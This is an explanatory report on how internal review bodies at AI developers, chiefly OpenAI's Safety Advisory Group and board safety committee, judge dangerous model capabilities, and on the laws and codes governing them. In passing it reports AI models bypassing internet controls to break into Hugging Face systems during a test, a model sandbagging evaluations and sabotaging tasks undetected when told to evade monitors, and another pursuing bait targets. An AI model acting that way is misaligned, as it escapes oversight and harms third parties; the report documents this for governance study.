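# Can Internal Review Bodies Judge the Dangerous Capabilities of Frontier AI?

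## What are internal review bodies, and what do they decide?

An internal review body is a committee, board or officer inside an AI developer that reviews a model's risks before the company decides whether to continue training it, let employees use it or release it. These bodies work under a safety framework, the developer's own published rules for testing models, setting danger levels and choosing protections. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

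The committee that applies the rules has to approve or stop a model whose danger may lie in virology, operating system security or the automation of AI research. Its members may know only one of those fields, or none, and they work largely from their colleagues' reports. They have to decide what the results mean, and then how much risk the company may impose on people outside it.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. How much the help matters depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than without it. For example, a model gives little uplift if it only repeats a textbook the user already has. The threshold for severe harm varies, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely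 injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new laws, also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. The developer sets the threshold in advance and runs capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached it. These evaluations depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A safeguard reduces the risk from a capability but may leave the capability itself intact. For example, the model may refuse certain requests, software may monitor what users ask for, or the developer may restrict access to vetted customers. Residual risk is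 the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

Reviewers therefore have to judge what the model can do and whether the risk that remains with safeguards on is low enough. The first judgement rests mostly on evidence, though the evidence can be thin. The second also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle.

OpenAI has most of the types of body that make these judgements. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from across the company appointed by top management, reviews the evidence and gives advice. The CEO, or another executive the CEO designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions. For European purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversee risk. Two companies can also share a body, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the Deployment Safety Board, whose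 job was to approve releases in the GPT-4 period.

### How OpenAI decides on a model

OpenAI set out the roles in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, calls that document the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks and refers to it for the details of who decides on a deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework. That same month, OpenAI was applying the 2025 thresholds to a model called Astra, which it released on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its highest danger level, and its path to release provides evidence of how the procedure works in practice.

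OpenAI's safety rules cover every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that it plans to release. They also cover agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only staff will use, if these substantially advance capabilities. A big change in how an existing model reaches users is covered as well, such as publishing its weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. When it is unclear whether the rules apply, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides before the model is tested. The SAG also approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and the company derives its thresholds from them. The group therefore makes judgements about biology and hacking before it sees any test results.

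The framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, while a model at Critical opens a route with no precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with a novice who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help. The framework calls for safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical. None of these thresholds is defined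 as a test score. To apply the High threshold in biology, a reviewer has to estimate what novices could have managed with the tools of 2021, as well as measure the model.

Testing starts with automated evaluations, which OpenAI calls scalable because it can run them on every covered model. These evaluations measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. In biology, the questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. To draw out the model's capabilities, testers use the most powerful settings, the best supporting software they have, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later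 find ways to get more out of the model.

Automated tests can quickly become too easy to measure the limits of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, the possibility that the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

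Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how the SAG interprets them. The SAG then has three main options. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the matching safeguards. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a deeper study. The SAG doesn't base its finding on the scores alone, because OpenAI wants a "holistic judgment" that also accounts for how sound the tests were.

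A low score on a good test can help rule out a capability, but a high score on a proxy test does not prove that the model has the capability, as OpenAI acknowledges in the 2026 framework. OpenAI has responded cautiously, treating models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did this with Astra on 7 August 2026, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

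A deeper study can involve human experts attacking the model or consulting on its answers, outsiders running their own evaluations, or laboratory trials. The SAG may also ask for anything else it wants. Deeper study was decisive for Astra. OpenAI found that, in expert-led tests against a hardened browser, the model built a chain of attacks that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

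That covers only what the model can do. For the other judgement, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. They first list the plausible ways severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment. They then match safeguards to each one, and set out how to measure how well each safeguard works and what level it has to reach. The report must also assess the residual risk and describe any notable limits of the information. OpenAI asks for separate safeguards against a malicious user and against a misaligned model, one that takes harmful actions of its own accord.

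The SAG weighs both reports and again has three options. It can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose other terms of release or stronger protections. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as targeted and undisruptive as the risk allows. The SAG may also ask outside specialists for an opinion but is not required to.

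"Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, and the figures for Astra show why that matters. On the company's test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated hacking exercise with bait targets planted around the assigned task, Sol pursued the bait in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions and limited who could use the most advanced hacking abilities. These are large improvements, and the safeguards work in layers, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. But someone had to decide that, with those other layers in place, it was acceptable for a model that could break into well-protected systems unaided to fail to refuse 8.5% of these requests. Virologists and security engineers can say how bad the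 failures would be, but their expertise gives them no special standing to decide how many are tolerable.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI knew of this weakness when it released Astra, and justified the release on the grounds that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

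The standard for Critical models was also unsettled. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of reaching Critical, OpenAI was still planning the update. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest run. It then published *Path to Astra*, which both described the protections a Critical cyber model needs and judged Astra's sufficient. The reviewers may have had a fuller standard in private, but nobody outside the company could check the judgement against a standard that existed beforehand.

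The SAG must also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This means the SAG's members also have to assess a competitor's model, which they know mostly from the outside.

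The SAG sends all its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates. The leadership makes the final decision and may accept any residual risk. It can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster", or block a decision by withholding its advice. If a danger develops quickly, the company can ask the SAG for an urgent review, and the SAG's chair is to work with the leadership on an immediate response.

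The board is the last body in the procedure, and its SSC can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. If necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Only the board can overrule the CEO, but the framework does not require its consent before release. A reversal therefore depends on the directors learning of a problem and acting on it, possibly after the model is already in use. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

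OpenAI has not published who did what in the case of Astra. *Path to Astra* presents both judgements as the company's own and does not mention the SAG, the executive who decided or the SSC. Readers can therefore examine the evidence in some detail but cannot tell how far the committee agreed with the outcome.

### Reviews before a model reaches the staff

The 2025 procedure focuses mostly on the moment before release, and an incident in July 2026 showed the limits of that timing. During an internal hacking evaluation, OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main one involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a review timed to a launch would never have covered it.

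OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

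In research a model works in isolation, but once employees use it for their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and source code, and parts of its infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that before this happens, OpenAI tests whether the model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, and how easily others can monitor it. Some of these tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of real work by the company's programming assistant, Codex, to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI described an earlier version of this check for Astra, an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

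The SAG has a looser role in these earlier reviews than in a release. It may examine the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The SAG also decides when employees disagree about whether to make a safety incident public.

OpenAI wants to go further than reports and reviews. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as other safety-critical industries rely on. The company calls this an aspiration and doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power. Reviewers would have to find any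 flaws in the developer's argument that continuing is safe, which is harder than checking whether a score crossed a threshold.

### What reviewers at other companies have to find

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for some accountability, such as internal or outside oversight. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. The frameworks differ considerably in what a reviewer must establish. The table covers six developers' documents as of December 2025, using weapons as the example. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

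| Developer and framework | What the reviewers have to establish | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | The model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with 2021 tools | Yes |
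| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Yes |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | The model would uniquely enable a listed scenario, such as a small, low-skilled group succeeding at complex biological work | Yes |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | The model gives meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one | Yes |
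| xAI, Risk Management Framework | The model's results on chosen measures, set against numerical thresholds for malicious use | None listed |

Two competent committees could reach different findings about the same model under these rules without either making a mistake. Suppose a model helps a science graduate with a known pathogen, but a determined graduate could get similar help elsewhere. Meta's reviewers have to consider those alternatives because its rule includes the word "uniquely". OpenAI's reviewers count them only if they existed in 2021. Google DeepMind's reviewers have to estimate how much harm would follow as well as what the model can do, which requires some knowledge of who might attempt an attack.

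The frameworks also call for expert judgement at different stages. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still developing. That leaves much of the judgement to whoever reads the results. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, so its reviewers have less to interpret, but someone must first choose a benchmark that tracks the danger and a meaningful cut-off. A committee without a biologist might apply such a rule correctly and have no way of knowing that the rule was a poor one.

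### Four tests for a review body

A body that makes these two judgements needs expertise, independence, access and authority, however its framework is worded. Its members need to know enough about the dangerous field, and about testing AI models, to see what the evidence does and does not establish. They need to be able to reach an unwelcome finding without endangering their own jobs, pay or standing. They need access to the model, the full results and the people who ran the tests, early enough to fix any problems. The body also needs the power to delay a model, stop it or change the terms of its release, even when the people who want to go ahead disagree.

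## What does the law require of them?

Most laws in this area require an AI company to explain how it reviews dangerous models, but they do not require its reviewers to be competent. A company with a weak committee can therefore meet the requirement by describing that committee honestly, whereas it would have to change the committee if the law required competence.

| Rules | Is a review body mandatory? | Who must sit on it? | What must it be able to stop? |
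|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, but the company must describe its governance | No requirement | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, but the company must describe its governance in detail | No requirement | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Not strictly, though a board committee is the standard way to comply | No set members; the qualifications apply to testing teams | The company itself must stop if it finds the risk unacceptable |
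| China, ethics review rules of 2023 | Yes, for ethically sensitive AI research | At least seven people, including technical, ethical and legal experts and outsiders | Research projects |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No, it is optional | Mostly left to the company | Nothing specified |
| Undertakings to two US attorneys general (OpenAI only) | Yes | A chair who is not a director of the for-profit company | Model releases, even below the risk thresholds |

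### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework.

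The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Three of them concern review bodies directly. The company has to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it uses third parties to assess the risks, and what internal governance makes sure all this happens. The act doesn't require a committee, set any qualifications or give anyone the power to stop a launch. Going by the text alone, a company could comply by describing a process in which one product manager reads the test results and approves the release.

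The act does require a company to follow the framework it has written. If a company writes that a committee reviews every model and then skips the review, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that commits to a detailed review takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. A company can also rewrite its framework without permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

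California law focuses more on what large developers disclose about their risk assessments than on whether those assessments are sound. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and no official has to agree with the reviewers before the model is released.

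The whistleblower rules may do more for a worried reviewer. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would cover many of the people who test models or review the results. A company may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. A concern that a review committee dismissed could still reach the board, although the model might already be in use by then.

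An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its list of ten subjects is almost the same as California's, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each one, according to the State Senate's bill text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). That wording gives the state better grounds to object to a vague framework, but the act still doesn't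 require a committee or qualified reviewers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators also removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections before the bill was final.

The more important difference is that New York will have a dedicated regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Developers will fund the office, and they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with it. The statement must name the company's main owners and contacts, but not the people who judge its models. The office may write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. It could probably make companies publish who sits on their review bodies and what expertise those members have. It is less clear whether it could require members to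 be qualified, since its express power to add requirements concerns information. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with weapons, large-scale hacking and loss of control over a model. The Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they do so. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter call it voluntary in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing does not prove that a company has complied with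 the Act.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a duty that neither state law contains. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they aren't, it must add protections, reassess the model, and withhold, restrict or recall it as necessary. But the signatory writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.

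The Code also divides the work inside the company. Someone must oversee how the company handles risk, someone must manage the risks, someone must support and monitor that work, and someone must give the board assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a company has met this duty if it follows a particular arrangement:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the process.
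- Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risks and has no responsibility for research or products.
- A head of internal audit or a similar person checks the system and reports to the board.

The Code expects companies to have an oversight committee, but a company can choose another structure and argue that it is good enough. Smaller companies can give the oversight role mainly to a single board member. The Code's clearest independence rule separates the executive who monitors risk from the people who build the models. That rule doesn't cover the directors on the oversight committee, and the Code never defines what makes an internal body independent.

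The Code is most specific about the expertise of evaluation teams, which must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for. It lists signs of this expertise, such as a PhD or equivalent experience, the design of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. The teams must also get enough computing power and time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, they get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

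Only the people who run the tests need these qualifications, not the committee that oversees the process or the executives who decide on a release. Signatories must give people with risk responsibilities adequate staff, money, information and computing power, so a committee without a biologist could ask for one. But the committee could also comply while accepting the conclusion of a report on biological weapons that none of its members fully understands.

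Outside evaluation gives some protection against that. Signatories must have qualified external evaluators test the model as well, and these evaluators cannot depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The Code allows two exceptions:

- **The model is as safe as an earlier one.** The company must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks beyond a negligible margin, and there must be no known difference that would materially increase the risk.
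- **The company cannot find anyone qualified.** It must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

The exception for similar models is reasonable for minor updates, though the company itself decides whether the models are similar. The exception for a failed search for qualified evaluators is more worrying, because they are likely to be hardest to find when a danger is new, which is also when the company's own reviewers have the least experience.

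The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, then checks the work. A signatory must send it a report that justifies the decision to proceed and explains how the company made it, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. The AI Office may also ask for records of key decisions. This is far more than California will receive, but the report isn't due until the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, but it can act afterwards, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

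### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both California and the EU. In California, it is the framework that the company must follow by law. In the EU, it is the public summary of a fuller document that goes to the AI Office.

The framework's section on outside experts begins, "We may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI lists independent evaluations, attempts to break the safeguards, and expert opinions to help the Safety Advisory Group assess a release as examples. This is probably enough for SB 53, which only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties. The European Code makes external evaluation mandatory unless an exception applies. OpenAI may well commit to more in the version it gives the AI Office, but a member of the public who reads only the summary would conclude that outside review is at the company's discretion.

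OpenAI is similarly brief about who is responsible. One subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for compliance in California, and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible in Europe. The framework doesn't describe what the Irish company's directors know about biology or hacking, or how they could stop a release that the leadership had approved. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the framework. The board's SSC and the Irish directors receive important updates "for oversight", but the framework doesn't state that they must consent.

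Some of the commitments are firm. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and California could penalize it for breaking that commitment. But a prosecutor would have to show that the risk was unacceptable by a standard that OpenAI sets.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, calls the document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. It points out that the newer document contains no promise to halt development of a model that reaches Critical, and does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. The newer document also applies mostly to models released to the public. OpenAI says the two differ because the Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond current legal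 requirements.

That is a legitimate way to organise the two documents, and it lets a company try out stricter rules without making each one a legal liability. But it also puts OpenAI's strictest promises in the document that is harder to enforce. A breach of the Frontier Governance Framework is itself a violation of SB 53. To punish a breach of the Preparedness Framework, the state would probably have to argue that the Frontier Governance Framework incorporates it, or that OpenAI made a materially false statement about how it manages risk. Critics have already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

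### The undertakings that bind OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's SSC has stronger legal backing than any other review body at the company, and that backing comes from charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which controlled the business that grew out of it. When OpenAI sought to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected on behalf of the public. In October 2025 they agreed not to, in return for commitments from OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, an earlier analysis, OpenAI's December 2024 proposal envisioned a separate philanthropic nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety.

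The commitments keep the SSC within the nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can demand safeguards and halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The directors can therefore stop a model if they think the tests were poor or the framework overlooks a danger, without having to prove that the model has crossed a threshold.

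The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that a contract must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over OpenAI's actions on safety and security. That goes beyond the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't require the board's consent. OpenAI has not published the contract's wording, so outsiders cannot tell which actions need approval. As of September 2026, OpenAI had also not updated the Preparedness Framework to reflect the committee's power, as Not For Private Gain observed.

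The agreement also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders, when deciding on safety and security. The SSC's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. The company must supply the nonprofit with the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone.

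The agreement names the committee's first chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, but it sets no qualifications for his successor or the other members. A future committee could consist entirely of people who have never evaluated an AI model. The committee's independence also depends heavily on Kolter, who was the only one of its four members not on the board of the for-profit company when the agreement took effect.

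Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He later testified, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. The power is therefore more than a formality, though nobody outside knows which models were involved or what worried the committee.

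Others doubt that the committee can use its authority well. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in a report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Nearly a year later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to oversight. OpenAI had also not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which the agreement required it to do within a year. The company had an enforceable duty to provide resources, but the part-time directors had to ask for them.

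These commitments bind only OpenAI. The attorneys general had leverage because a charity controlled the company. They have no similar leverage over Google or Meta, whose review bodies have only the powers that management and the board choose to give them.

### China and South Korea

China requires some companies to have an ethics review committee. Its Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), in force since December 2023, apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals. An organisation working on AI must set up a committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including both men and women, people from outside the organisation, and experts in the relevant technology and in fields such as ethics and law. It can refuse to approve a project, and the organisation must register the committee with the state.

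Certain kinds of research need a further review by outside experts, which the authorities arrange. These include work on AI systems that can mobilise public opinion, and on highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings that pose safety or health risks. The committee considers the experts' conclusions when making its final decision. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures for AI ethics, which also provided for review committees.

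This comes much closer to requiring a competent body than anything in California or New York law. But the rules are aimed at research ethics in general, and the AI entries on the list do not mention help with biological weapons or hacking. A committee could have the required mix of members and still have no one who can tell whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen.

South Korea has taken a looser approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for ethics committees inside companies and research organisations but does not require them. Organisations that set one up decide most of the details of how it works.

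### Should the law set qualifications for reviewers?

There is a reasonable case for leaving companies some freedom, because knowledge of how to test dangerous capabilities changes quickly and a law that fixed a committee's membership could soon require the wrong people. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues accept alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety. For very new fields, where few people would otherwise qualify, they accept experience from a neighbouring field in place of three years' direct work. Flexible rules can still be demanding. CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing at the time.

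A legal requirement for competent reviewers would also be hard to draft. Hochul complained that the first version of the RAISE Act imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A law that demanded "competent" reviewers without defining the term would invite the same complaint. If the law defined competence precisely, a company might appoint people with the right certificates and ignore someone with better judgement.

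Critics think the American laws are too flexible. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found that it aligns with them only partially or vaguely. It calls the act foundational but limited, and questions whether a system built around disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. Disclosure works only if outsiders can recognise a bad judgement from what the company publishes, and the company is most likely to redact the most sensitive evidence.

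The argument for flexibility is also much stronger for testing methods than for the make-up of the review body. Nobody knows which biology test will be most informative in two years, but a committee judging biological risk will still need independence, authority and someone who understands biology. Laws on human-subjects research already set membership rules for review committees, while the bills before Congress on frontier AI have yet to pass. The European Code has a usable list of qualifications for the people who test models, which its drafters could adapt for the people who judge the results.

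## What must a reviewer know to judge a dangerous capability?

A verdict on a dangerous capability depends on several inferences. Someone must describe how a model could lead to severe harm, choose tasks that stand in for that harm, get the model to do its best on them, compare the results with a threshold, and estimate how well the safeguards would hold. An error at any step affects the verdict. The steps also require different kinds of expertise, so a committee that is strong on one can still miss a serious error in another.

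### From threat to verdict

Judging a dangerous capability starts with a threat model that identifies what stops attackers today, because a model adds little danger by helping with a step that was already easy. In biology, identifying this takes someone who has done the laboratory work and seen where it goes wrong, and preferably someone who has studied people who attempted attacks. Older industries have methods for finding threats, such as listing how each part of a system could fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that frontier AI can strain these methods, which engineers developed for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. Past incidents are also a limited guide. Many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attracted attention, and no database can include a kind of disaster that has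 never happened.

OpenAI applies its full procedure to a danger only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Tests must also be able to measure the capability closely. This last requirement is sensible for a procedure that relies on test results, but it means that a danger nobody can measure well gets lighter treatment. OpenAI puts such dangers in "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds.

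Testers can't let a model help with a real attack, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that should require the same abilities. Judging whether they do takes both specialists in the field, who know what the real work involves, and people trained in measurement, who know how a test can end up measuring something else. Ziosi and colleagues note that real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to score, while most assessments study a single model in isolation.

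Judging elicitation calls for engineers who have built working AI agents. They would know how much better a model does with more attempts, more computing time or better tools, and whether the testers gave it enough of each. According to Ziosi and colleagues, testers may give a model less of all three than its later users will have, and small changes in a prompt's wording can shift the results considerably. Even a distinguished virologist might miss these problems in a report on biological weapons, though an engineer might not notice that any virology student could answer the test questions.

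To compare the result with the threshold, a reviewer must estimate how well people would do without the model. In biology, people who have trained beginners in a laboratory have some sense of this, and a statistician can work out how much certainty the data allow. Even then, the result measures only a capability, and Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to estimate risk from it.

The last estimate concerns the safeguards and requires people who attack systems for a living. In older fields, engineers know the limits of a protective measure from years of use. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence that AI safeguards work as severely limited, because many safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record outside the laboratory. A filter that survives two weeks of attacks by a hired team could still fail once many thousands of people have had a year to try to break it.

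### What a pass is worth

This example, with invented numbers, shows why elicitation matters so much. Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Their test catches the capability 80% of the time when it is present, and clears a harmless model 90% of the time. The test finds nothing, so the model passes.

The chance that the capability is there anyway is the share of passes that come from dangerous models:

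(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69, or about 9%.

If the testers gave the model poor tools and too few attempts, the test might catch the capability only 50% of the time. The chance that a model has the capability despite passing would then rise to about 19%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 such models, of which 300 have the capability.

| | Good elicitation | Weak elicitation |
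|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 60 | 150 |
| Harmless models that pass | 630 | 630 |
| All models that pass | 690 | 780 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | About 9% | About 19% |

The two reports could look almost identical to a committee, since the test would have found no dangerous capability in either case. If the company had decided to accept a risk of up to 10%, it should release the model in the first case and hold it back in the second. A reviewer can't tell which case it is without being able to judge how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities.

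The starting estimate of 30% also matters, and it should rise as models improve. If reviewers began at 60%, a pass on the better test would still leave a 25% chance of danger. A company that keeps the same test for several generations of models will therefore get less and less reassurance from a pass, even if the test works as well as before.

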